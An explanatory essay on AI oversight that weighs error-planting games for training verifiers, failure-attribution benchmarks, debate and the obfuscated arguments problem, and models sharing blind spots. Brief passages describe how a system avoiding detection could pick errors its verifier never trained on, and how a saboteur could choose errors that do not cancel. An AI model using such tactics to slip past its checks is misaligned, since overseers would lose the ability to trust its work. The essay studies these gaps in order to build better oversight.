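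A verifier can check a slanted summary against the full report, but here it has no correct version to compare against. If it had the correct running total, it would find a gap of more than 5% after three steps. Usually it has only the previous step's output, and each step is nearly right relative to that output.

### Three ways for a long run to fail

An early error can spread. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, describe a team of agents that had to use a company's data to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in the first quarter of 2024. At step 2, one agent retrieved a file with the wrong date. Evidence of the mistake appeared only at step 11, and the team's final answer was wrong. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that this delay makes it hard to tell which step was responsible.

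Small errors can also accumulate, as they do in the hospital estimate and in the drug trial's twenty cleaning choices.

Finally, steps can be harmless alone and harmful together. Suppose the drug-trial agent leaves missing blood-pressure readings blank and discards any reading below 40 as impossible. A perturber records missing readings as 0 and removes that rule. The first change alone is harmless because the rule discards the zeros, and the second alone is harmless because there are no zeros to discard. With both changes, the zeros enter the averages, and whichever group missed more visits seems to have lower blood pressure.

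### Planting a fault and letting the run continue

As with a flawed design, the perturber can alter one step and let the agents continue from there instead of editing the finished work. The later steps then follow from the error as they would in a natural failure.

In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method on systems of several cooperating AI agents. They first collected runs that reached the right answer, with the agents' randomness turned off so that any later failure would come from the planted error. A language model then corrupted each run by altering what an agent read or replacing what the agent wrote. It followed a plan that named one or more agents and the types of error each should make. The 14 error types came from an earlier analysis of more than 150 natural failures and include withholding information from other agents and skipping a necessary check.

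Kong and colleagues kept each spoiled run that failed and used the plan as its answer key. This gave them 9,533 failed runs from six agent systems and six sets of tasks.

Zhang and colleagues planted faults in much the same way but altered only one step per run. They also labelled natural failures. For these, a model that knew the right answer went through the failed run from the beginning, proposed a correction to each step, and had the agents redo everything after it. The label is the "decisive error":

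*t*\* = the earliest step *t* such that correcting step *t* alone turns failure into success

The model was told not to reveal the whole solution in its corrections, but a hint at an early step that didn't cause the failure could still make the run succeed, and the label would then be too early.

### What a decisive step cannot describe

The definition works for an early error that spreads, but not for the other two kinds of failure, as the table shows. Here the hospital estimate counts as a failure if it is more than 5% too high.

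| | Plant one change in a sound run | Correct one step in the failed run | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early error that spreads | The run fails | Correcting the early step rescues it | The early step |
| Twenty small errors | The estimate is 2% too high and passes | The estimate is still 46% too high | None |
| Two jointly harmful steps | The run succeeds | Correcting either step rescues it | The earlier of the two |

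A game that plants one fault at a time would discard each of the twenty small errors as harmless. A search for the decisive step in the finished estimate would find none, because the agent would have to correct 18 of the 20 adjustments to get within 5%. For the two jointly harmful steps, the search labels only one as decisive.

Some researchers acknowledge these limits. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines a decisive step only for runs that a single correction would rescue. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a run may contain several candidate steps, and they choose the earliest, citing Occam's razor. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs a model to find the "SINGLE critical step" and, if a flawed strategy recurs, to blame the step that introduced it. That rule is sensible when later steps copy the first, but it would be arbitrary for twenty separate adjustments, none of which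 caused the others.

Larger collections still label only one error per run. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by injecting one controlled error into a successful run and kept only if the outcome changed. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026), Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues tested methods on 2,586 failed runs from other collections, each annotated with exactly one decisive step. A run with one annotated error may contain others, but a verifier gets no credit for finding them.

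Aegis is more flexible, because its answer key is a set of agents and error types. A plan could have five agents each make a small mistake. But the validity check tests only the whole plan. If one of the five mistakes was enough to make the run fail, the key still lists all five, and a verifier that names only that one loses credit for the other four.

### Accuracy on planted and natural failures

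Kong and colleagues trained small open models on their planted failures, then tested them on new planted failures and on Who&When, a collection of 184 natural failures in which people marked the responsible agent and step. The table gives F1 scores for naming the responsible agents.

| Model | Planted: before training | Planted: after | Natural: before training | Natural: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
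| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 60.0 | 40.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.8 | 76.5 | 49.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 | 64.8 | 27.8 | 45.5 |

After training, the 14-billion-parameter model more than doubled its score on planted failures but gained only about one point on natural ones. OpenAI's o3, which did not have this training, scored 40.3 on the planted failures and 53.1 on the natural ones. Qwen3-8B improved considerably on natural failures, but it started far behind and only reached the level the other models were already at.

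Kong and colleagues describe this as strong generalisation, which seems generous. They also found that longer training kept improving the score on planted failures, while the score on natural ones peaked after two passes through the data. They suspect the models had begun to learn the style of the planted errors. They used this result to decide when to stop training, so the natural scores above are, if anything, slightly too high.

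AgenTracer's results look better. The next table shows how often each model identified the exact decisive step without being given the correct answer to the task. The short runs in Who&When have at most ten turns, while the long ones average 52. The last three columns come from AgenTracer's own test set.

| Model | Who&When, short runs | Who&When, long runs | Coding | Maths | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
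| Qwen3-8B before training | 5.6% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| The same model after training | 37.3% | 20.7% | 18.9% | 57.6% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, untrained | 38.8% | 19.0% | 11.0% | 46.0% | 29.8% |

Training greatly improved the small model on natural failures, bringing it to about the level of a much larger one. But the training data mixed planted faults with natural failures that researchers had labelled by replay, so the gain cannot be attributed to the planted faults. The reward was also less strict than the test, giving 61% of the credit for the step to a guess one step off and 14% to a guess two steps off.

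Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues offer a more direct hint that natural failures are better training data than planted ones. Their method, SOAP, learns from failed runs with unlabelled errors. Using Qwen3.5-9B, it found the decisive step in 47.6% of the short runs in Who&When and 34.5% of the long ones. StepFinder, which trains on deliberately corrupted runs with the faulty step labelled, found it in 15.9% and 13.3%. However, the SOAP researchers tested StepFinder themselves, and SOAP still needed some labelled runs to choose its settings. The two methods also differ in much more than their training data.

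None of these scores measure false alarms, because every run in these tests failed and the verifier has that information. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces a benchmark that could measure them. It contains 1,423 natural runs from software engineering, computer use and science. Of these, 538 were correct, and people verified the first mistake in each of the others.

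### When the damage looks worse than the cause

An early error often causes obvious problems in later steps. In one of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover from an irrelevant page. A verifier that scores each step separately tends to pick one of the failed recovery attempts, because they look worse than the click.

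SOAP corrects for this by passing suspicion from later steps back to earlier ones. It first scores each step using a language model's internal representation of it. It then adds a share of each later step's score, weighted by how strongly the model attends to the earlier step when processing the later one. On the short runs in Who&When, this raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%.

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) addresses the problem that failure attribution tends to become less accurate as runs get longer. Its filter, DuoTrace, learns what successful runs look like. Given a failed run, it selects the 20% of steps that look most unusual and passes them, with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls, to a language model that identifies the source of the failure. Across six methods, the filter raised accuracy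 at identifying the exact step by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 16.3% to 29.9%, and the best combination reached 50.0%.

Both methods should help most when one step stands out or when the failure traces back to one step. DuoTrace also compares each step with the average for its own run. If all twenty adjustments in the hospital estimate are equally generous, the average shifts with them and none looks unusual. The filter would still send some of the steps to the language model, but that selection would no longer show that the whole series is biased in one direction. For failures with several causes, the researchers assess how well the filter ranks the steps instead of assuming a single cause.

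Planted errors can also become visible too soon. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, describes a training collection in which every injected error becomes visible at the step where it happens. The runs in that collection average 3.8 steps. In the paper's own test set, the median error takes 17 steps to become visible.

### Replaying subsets of the changes

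To plant accumulated or jointly harmful errors, a perturber has to change several steps in one run, which single-step games forbid. The validity check then has to show that the changes cause the failure together. The most direct way is to undo some of them, rerun the task, and see whether it still fails.

Let *v*(*S*) be the share of reruns that fail when only the changes in the set *S* are present. For the two changes to the blood-pressure data, there are four cases:

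| Changes present | *v*(*S*) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Zeros for missing readings | 0 |
| No rule against impossible readings | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

This pattern proves that the two changes form an error in this run only when both are present. The answer key can then require the verifier to name both changes.

Each change is either present or absent, so *n* changes have 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets, or 1,048,576 for twenty changes. Trying all of these would take about twelve days if the work is a script that runs in one second, and about twenty years if an agent needs ten minutes for each rerun.

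Jaineet Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses such subsets to divide responsibility for natural failures. His method relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a result among those who produced it. It adds the changes one at a time, records how much each raises the chance of failure, and averages over every possible order. For two changes, the share of the first is

φ₁ = ½[*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2})]

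In the blood-pressure example, one change gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½, and so does the other. Each of the twenty equal adjustments gets 1/20. Shah avoids the exponential computation by sampling a limited number of orders, which makes the answer less precise. In a small simulated system where two steps had to go wrong together, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step roughly zero. The correct total was 0.91. He has validated the method only on simulated systems, where the right answer was known by construction.

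He also explains why testing one step at a time is unreliable when agents behave randomly. If an agent redoes step 3, it also redoes every later step, so the run may succeed because step 8 happened to go better. His single-step test therefore assigns the failure to the latest step at which redoing the decision still makes a measurable difference, whereas AgenTracer assigns it to the earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed. When two steps cause a failure only in combination, the two methods can pick different steps.

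A perturber has an advantage over someone investigating a natural failure, because it can restore the original steps. It may also not need to test every subset of the changes. For the hospital estimate, 42 reruns would establish most of what matters: one with no changes, one with all twenty, twenty with a single change, and twenty with a single change removed. The check should record the size of the error as well as whether the run failed, because on a pass-or-fail measure, removing one adjustment appears to do nothing, even though the estimate falls from 49% too high to 46%. These reruns could still miss some interactions, such as two changes that cancel each other out.

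Another approach is to track the chance of success along the run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates this chance for 47 failed runs of a coding agent by having the agent continue repeatedly from different points. The median position of the decisive step was 28% of the way through the run, and seven of the runs showed no explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit. Tracking the chance of success takes at most one estimate per step. A sudden drop would suggest one serious error, and a long decline would suggest many small ones. The estimates would reveal less about steps that are harmful only in combination, because the chance of success might barely move until the second one.

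The perturber could also plant a single cause instead of twenty separate changes. It might tell the agent at the start that the hospital's managers expect a high figure, and leave the agent to make its own adjustments. Researchers would then compare many estimates made with and without that remark, which needs only two conditions. The errors would probably be more natural, but the answer key would show only that the remark shifted the estimates on average, not which adjustments it affected in a given run.

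Whichever method the perturber uses, the game also needs sound runs whose steps deviate by the same amount. If ten adjustments are 2% too high and ten are 2% too low, the final estimate is only 0.4% too low. A verifier that objects to every 2% deviation will flag this run too, while one that adds up the deviations will pass it. The verifier's answer should state the direction and approximate size of the total error, since naming three of the twenty steps would not identify it.

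Deliberate sabotage can have any of these structures. Replay cannot distinguish sabotage from an accident because it measures only the effects of the agent's changes. But accidental errors often affect the result in different directions and partly cancel, while a saboteur can choose errors that do not cancel.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Replay requires something that can run again and an outcome to check, and an argument may have neither. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the consequences for debate, a form of oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. One system supports its claim with smaller claims. Its opponent challenges one of them, and the debate moves to that claim. This repeats until the judge can settle a point directly. The judge never has to follow the whole argument, but the method depends on the honest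 side being able to find the flaw in a wrong argument.

Barnes and Christiano called the difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a wrong argument rests on 100 smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can work out which. The honest opponent may have excellent reasons to think the conclusion is wrong, but if it picks a claim at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. It also can't win by saying there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument of the same length, and the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

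Researchers know where a planted error is, but they may not know where an obfuscated argument fails, because even its author doesn't know. They might still know that the conclusion is false, as Kirchner and colleagues did when they compared final answers, and could reward a verifier for rejecting it. A game that gives credit only for locating the error would score the honest opponent at about 1%, even if the opponent was right about every conclusion.

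In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply. The prover still divides its claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low.

In a simplified version of the example, the estimator gives each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. The prover doesn't know which claim is false, so it can't show which estimate is wrong. If the conclusion needs all 100 claims and the estimates are treated as independent, its probability is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The judge therefore has no reason to accept the conclusion, even though nobody has found the flaw.

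But the same thing could happen to a sound argument. If all 100 claims are true, estimating each at 99% is off by only one point per claim but lowers the conclusion's probability from 100% to 37%. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore assume that arguments are stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Under this and other assumptions, they prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. It is an open question how many of the true claims that matter in practice have stable arguments.

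The hospital estimate fails a similar test, since changing each adjustment by 2% moves the total by almost half. A verifier that required stability would reject the estimate even if all twenty adjustments were correct. To pass, the agent would need separate support for the figure, such as the cost of similar wings built recently.

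## The perturber can plant only errors it can conceive

The perturber has to come up with an error, deliberately or by chance, before it can plant it, whether the error is one changed digit or twenty biased steps. The verifier trains on the errors the perturber produces, so its training may omit kinds of error that the perturber can't come up with.

### What training covers

Let *P*(*e*) be the probability that the perturber plants error *e*, and *N*(*e*) the probability that an error by the overseen system is *e*. Let *m*(*e*) be the probability that the verifier misses it. Training lowers the miss rate on planted errors,

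*M*<sub>P</sub> = Σ *P*(*e*) *m*(*e*)

but oversight depends on the miss rate on the system's own errors,

*M*<sub>N</sub> = Σ *N*(*e*) *m*(*e*)

To connect the two, choose a number *c* and call an error covered if the system makes it at most *c* times as often as the perturber plants it. Let *w* be the share of the system's errors that are not covered. Then

*M*<sub>N</sub> ≤ *c* · *M*<sub>P</sub> + *w*

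Each covered error adds at most *c* times as much to *M*<sub>N</sub> as to *M*<sub>P</sub>, and uncovered errors together add at most *w*, even if the verifier misses them all. Suppose the verifier misses 2% of planted errors, *c* is 3, and 10% of the system's errors are uncovered. The verifier could then miss up to 16% of the system's errors.

This is a worst case, because verifiers do generalise, as CriticGPT did to bugs that nobody had planted. But that generalisation was observed in particular models, and the training does not guarantee it. A system trying to avoid detection can choose mostly uncovered errors, which pushes *w* towards 1 and leaves no guarantee.

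The formula also treats a planted error and a natural one as the same only if they are equally hard to detect. Wu and colleagues showed that matching the text is not enough, since their models missed natural errors identical to planted ones.

Rare errors are barely covered in practice. An error that the perturber plants once in a million rounds has about a 10% chance of appearing once in 100,000 rounds.

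### Ignorance, habit and shared blind spots

A verifier might never learn to object when a drug trial compares treated patients with people who declined to join. This may happen because the perturber fails to recognize that these groups can differ in health, so it never plants such a comparison in a report as an error.

A perturber may also be able to represent an error but never plant it. SPC's five error types and APRM's penalty for drifting from the starting model both steer the perturber towards familiar errors.

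Or the perturber and the verifier may both classify the comparison as sound because they started as copies of one model. This can do more damage than a gap in the training data, because the flawed design may end up among the work scored as correct, and a verifier that flagged it would then lose a point.

Researchers can partly separate these causes by questioning the models. If the perturber can explain the flaw when shown the comparison, it has the knowledge but the game doesn't elicit it. If neither player can explain the flaw but an unrelated model can, the players probably share a blind spot.

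### How varied planted errors are

Several measurements from 2026 suggest that habit considerably narrows the range of planted errors. The most detailed is in *SWE-at-Scale*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SPC. They reversed 13,407 bug fixes from 688 real Python projects, so that each became an example of introducing a bug, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on them. This model and a prompted general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then each tried 200 times to plant a bug in each of 50 files.

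| | Trained on reversed fixes | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of bug types per file (entropy) | 2.06 bits | 1.22 bits |
| Usable bugs that were not duplicates | 88% | 62% |

An entropy of 2.06 bits equals that of an even spread over about four types, and 1.22 bits that of an even spread over a little more than two. Two hundred attempts by the prompted model therefore produced very little variety in a typical file. The set-up may explain part of the gap, because in the main comparison the prompted model could edit only selected functions, while the trained one could edit anywhere in the file.

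*CWEEP* (2026), which presents a tool that scans circuit designs for security weaknesses, found similar repetition in a collection of 3,874 circuit modules with model-written bugs. The bugs in some categories reused a handful of templates with little variation. The choice of model matters too. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), faulty programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 differed from one another much more than GPT-4o's did. That study measured differences in the text, though, and programs with different text can contain the same mistake.

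Training against a verifier may further narrow the range of errors a perturber plants. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that adversarial models trained on their successes produce less varied attacks as they succeed more often. Once a perturber finds one kind of error that reliably gets past the verifier, training puts little pressure on it to find others until the verifier learns to catch that one.

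### Models accept their own mistakes

Most evidence for shared blind spots comes from models that check answers, not from error-injection games. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than the others', even after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was.

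The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A model that accepts another model's wrong answers half the time would accept equally convincing ones of its own 70% to 90% of the time.

When the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they still gave the same or a compatible answer in 79% of cases. Jin and colleagues had more success with narrower questions. They had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then had a fresh copy look for that detail without seeing either answer. An early version of this test caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the right ones.

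Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much accuracy rose when they counted only the answers a verifier accepted. If a model is right 60% of the time, and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked themselves, larger when they checked other models from the same family, and usually largest when they checked models from other families. Gains also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

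These results support using a verifier from a different family than the overseen system. The choice of perturber is less obvious. A perturber related to the overseen system would probably plant errors that are more relevant, but it would also share the system's blind spots and so would not plant errors there.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to find

The overseen system's ability also affects how hard its errors are to detect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 testing knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language.

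To compare errors fairly, the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong solution per model for each problem. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Some of that gap may exist because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer. But in all three subjects, nearly all verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when stronger models wrote them. The writer model's ability had much less effect on whether verifiers accepted correct solutions.

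Zhou and colleagues looked at individual examples for an explanation. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, and the verifier could detect the contradictions. Strong models were more likely to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The finished solution was wrong but had no visible contradiction, like a drug-trial report written from the start around the wrong comparison group.

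A capable model may also correct its more obvious errors before it submits a solution. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. If a weaker perturber mostly plants errors that the stronger model would have caught in its own work, the verifier trains on errors it will rarely see.

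A stronger verifier didn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the models writing the solutions got stronger. On language reasoning problems, both verifiers rejected fewer than half of the strongest model's wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

All these errors came from honest attempts. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) directly compares such errors with planted ones, using code that describes computer chips. Twelve models reviewed 42 designs, each with a bug that a language model had written by accident and with a planted change to a single operator. Most bugs of both kinds were easy to catch, but the reviewers missed the accidental ones 28 times out of 504, about three times as often as the planted ones, which they missed 9 times out of 504.

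The same study also gives a reason not to diagnose blind spots too quickly: an apparent blind spot can be a mistake in how designs were labeled faulty. Before the researchers audited the simulations that decided those labels, most reviewers seemed to fail on bugs from one specially trained model 30% to 50% of the time.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

If stronger models make different errors, a verifier trained on a weaker model's errors may become outdated. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training judges on answers from either a weaker or a stronger group of models, then testing them on answers from both groups. The weaker models, which were mostly older, solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, while the stronger models solved 42% to 50%.

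In each test, the judge saw a right and a wrong answer by the same model and had to pick the right one in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy on new questions for the training method that usually worked best.

| Judge | Answers being judged | Before training | Trained on weaker models | Trained on stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weaker models' | 30.8% | 58.5% | 57.6% |
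| Llama-3.1-8B | Stronger models' | 27.8% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | Weaker models' | 33.8% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| Ministral-8B | Stronger models' | 29.1% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | Weaker models' | 40.8% | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-24B | Stronger models' | 38.0% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Across three judges and three training methods, judges trained on weaker models' answers always did worse on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that these judges don't generalise to newer models. But the judges had scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the stronger models' answers before any training, so much of the drop may be because those answers are harder to judge.

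Comparing judges on the same answers is a cleaner test. On stronger models' answers, judges trained on stronger models' answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than judges trained on weaker models' answers. On weaker models' answers, the first group lost little, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the second. The pattern was similar on MMLU-Pro, whose questions depend more on knowledge, but the differences were smaller.

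These results are more encouraging for a weak perturber than they first appear. Training on weaker models' answers produced more than three quarters as much improvement as training on stronger models' answers in eight of the nine combinations of judge and method, and slightly less than half as much in the ninth. However, the two groups of models were not very far apart in ability, and the judge always knew that exactly one of the two answers was wrong.

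Updating an old judge was less effective than replacing it. Singh and colleagues gave judges trained on weaker models' answers a shorter round of training on stronger models' answers. This raised their accuracy on the stronger models' answers by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while training new judges on those answers raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. The larger gains from new judges contradict Singh and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the small gains from updating, that retraining from scratch would add little more.

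### Spoiling work is easier than producing it

A good reply is that a perturber need not be as capable as the system under oversight, because it starts with the correct answer and can make thousands of attempts, and because damaging something usually takes less skill than making it.

A chess beginner can spoil a grandmaster's game by giving away the queen, but any decent player would notice. To plant a subtler error, the beginner could run every legal move through a chess program to find one that looks natural but loses thirty moves later. The beginner wouldn't have to understand why the move loses, because computation and a strong validity check would make up for the lack of skill.

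The same method could work on the drug-trial report. If the data and the correct analysis are available, even a modest model could try thousands of data-cleaning rules and keep the combinations that exaggerate the drug's benefit. Xi and colleagues similarly kept only the planted errors that a fresh copy of the perturber failed to find. Knowing the original gives the perturber an advantage over a verifier of equal ability, and perhaps over a somewhat stronger one.

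A perturber can also plant errors it never thought of. The agents in *BugPilot* produced bugs by accident while adding features. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* proposes collecting the solver's failed repairs and using the resulting broken programs as new bugs. Tests identify the failures, so these bugs can include mistakes the solver would not recognise. But an agent can fail only at tasks it can attempt. The proposal describes these bugs as covering the agent's own coding capabilities, so they do not extend to programs that only a better agent could write.

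The reply therefore works when researchers have a solution they know is correct and a way to check which changes do real damage. It fails for flaws in work that the perturber could not have produced. Suppose an advanced system designs a drug trial around a statistical method that nobody else has used. A weaker perturber can change a number or delete a paragraph. But if the system had misunderstood when the method applies, its report might have differed from the sound one on every page, and the perturber cannot write that version.

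The report that the perturber starts from may also be unsound. If nobody can confirm that the system's original design is correct, the perturber may be adding a small error to work that already has a large one, and the verifier will learn to accept the large one.

### Stronger and more varied perturbers

The system under oversight may be the strongest model available, in which case developers could not solve this problem with a stronger perturber. They could use a copy of the system, but the copy would share its blind spots. If the system had harmful aims, the copy might also avoid planting the kinds of errors that could serve those aims later.

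A strong model can help without planting errors itself. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a stronger "teacher" model tries to fix the bugs that a smaller model plants, and its results show which bugs are worth learning from. In one project, the teacher fixed the bug planted before the smaller model was trained to plant bugs in one of four attempts, and the bug planted after that training in all four. The model learning to fix bugs succeeded in two of four attempts on each, so the later bug was difficult for the learner but one the teacher could reliably fix. This selection favours bugs within the teacher's ability, which raises the limit on difficulty but does not remove it.

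Perturbers from several developers should conceive of more kinds of error than one perturber would, but their blind spots overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models on one collection of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, the figures would have been 13% and 33%.

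Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities increase. If that continues, switching developers will help least with the most capable systems.

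The overlap also appears outside multiple-choice tests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of judges tended to make the same grading errors, even with each vendor's more expensive model. Some of this agreement may come from unclear grading rules or disagreement among the human graders. The study could not separate these causes from shared training.

Suppose two perturbers each fail to conceive of 20% of the system's errors. If their omissions were independent, together they would miss only 4%. If the omissions had a correlation of 0.5, together they would miss 12%. The second perturber would still help, but it would reduce the missed share by 8 percentage points instead of the 16 expected under independence.

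### Rewards for novelty

A game can reward the perturber for planting unusual errors. One simple rule adds a bonus of β · log₂(1/*f*), where *f* is the share of recent planted errors of the same type. With β set to 0.1, the bonus is 0.1 for a type that makes up half of recent errors and 0.5 for a type that makes up one in 32.

The bonus would discourage the perturber from repeating its usual errors, but it would not help it conceive of new ones, because it adds no knowledge. If the game sorts errors into types by their wording, the perturber can also earn the bonus by planting the same mistake in different words. Large bonuses would favour bizarre errors that no real system would make.

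Making the perturber more random has similar limits. In their study of reversed bug fixes, Chen and colleagues varied the model's temperature. A higher temperature makes a model choose less likely words more often. Raising it from 0 to 0.6 increased the variety of bug types from 0.53 to 1.17 bits. At 1.0, variety fell to 0.71 bits, and only 23% of attempts produced a usable bug, compared with 69% at 0.

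Another option is to take some choices away from the model. A model planting bugs in circuit designs can repeat earlier mistakes even when its prompt records them, so *BugGen 2.0* (2026) uses fixed algorithms to choose which part of the design gets each bug, and the model rewrites only that part. This spreads the bugs across the design, but each is a local edit.

Researchers can also plant errors in the same proportions as real ones. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) describes a program that does this with students' errors. In most categories, the planted share was within two percentage points of the real share. The largest mismatch involved the "cut", a command that stops a Prolog program from looking for more answers. Missing or unnecessary cuts made up 6.9% of students' errors but only 1.3% of planted ones. One likely reason is that the program can delete a cut only from a solution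 that contains one, so the starting work may not allow the errors researchers want.

### Errors from records and from experts

Real bugs do not depend on what a perturber can conceive, so they are a useful standard for judging planted ones. In *SWE-at-Scale*, software engineers compared planted bugs with real ones from the same projects and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter at work. They chose the planted bug 56% of the time when the trained model wrote the change directly, and 61% when it first described the bug in words. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fixed 92% of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified but only 48% of those the trained model wrote directly, although a vague bug report can also make a bug hard to fix.

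Scientific retraction notices and accident reports could serve the same purpose outside software. They are especially valuable because they describe errors that got past checks. However, they include only errors that someone eventually noticed, just as Chen and colleagues' collection includes only bugs that someone fixed. A notice may not explain exactly what went wrong, and the faulty version often has no corrected version to pair with it. Well-known cases may also appear in the verifier's training data, so the verifier may recognise the case instead of finding the flaw.

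These records also mostly describe human errors. A person who has worked on a trial for two years is unlikely to forget what it was measuring, but an AI agent might forget halfway through a long task. Incident reports about AI agents would cover such errors better, though they would describe systems that have already failed rather than the next generation.

Human experts can invent errors that no model in the game would generate. Their mistakes also seem to be less correlated than those of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, a group of experts with different training would probably overlook fewer kinds of error than a group of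 models.

But experts are slow. If each error took half an hour, one expert would need about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, to write as many as Chen and colleagues extracted from old bug fixes. Human-written errors aren't necessarily hard to catch either, since the models caught Litvak's first set almost at once. Experts would therefore be most useful for inventing new kinds of error that a model could then plant in many documents. They would still miss any kind they couldn't think of, and if no expert understands how a system works, they may not predict how it will fail.

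## What a detection score can and cannot certify

A verifier that finds 80% of the errors a perturber planted in a report may not have found about 80% of the errors nobody planted. In the 1970s, software engineers developed a formula that assumes the two rates are equal, and the formula makes it easy to see when this inference fails.

### Counting errors like fish

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some of them and checking what share of a later catch carries a mark. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, suggested counting bugs in much the same way. An engineer plants known errors in a program, a tester who doesn't know which errors those are searches for bugs, and the engineer calculates

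natural errors in total ≈ natural errors found ÷ detection rate on planted errors

A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, gives the example of a program with 80 natural errors and 20 planted ones. The tester finds 25 errors. If 5 of these are planted, the detection rate is 25%, and the 20 natural errors found imply the correct total of 80. If 6 are planted, the estimate drops to 63, and if 4 are planted, it rises to 105. A tester who found errors at random would often find one or two more or fewer planted errors than the expected 5, so 20 planted errors are too few for a useful estimate.

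The formula also assumes that the tester is equally likely to find any error. The Air Force report doubts this, because testers find some bugs at once and miss others however often they search. According to the report, when difficulty varies this much, the tester is in effect searching only for the easier bugs, and the estimate covers only those. Gerald Weinberg, who in 1970 recommended planting bugs to train and assess programmers, had a related worry. He took the idea from radar stations, where operators were shown fake aircraft, and he conceded that nobody could make a fake bug as realistic as a fake aircraft.

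### An estimate that misses most of what remains

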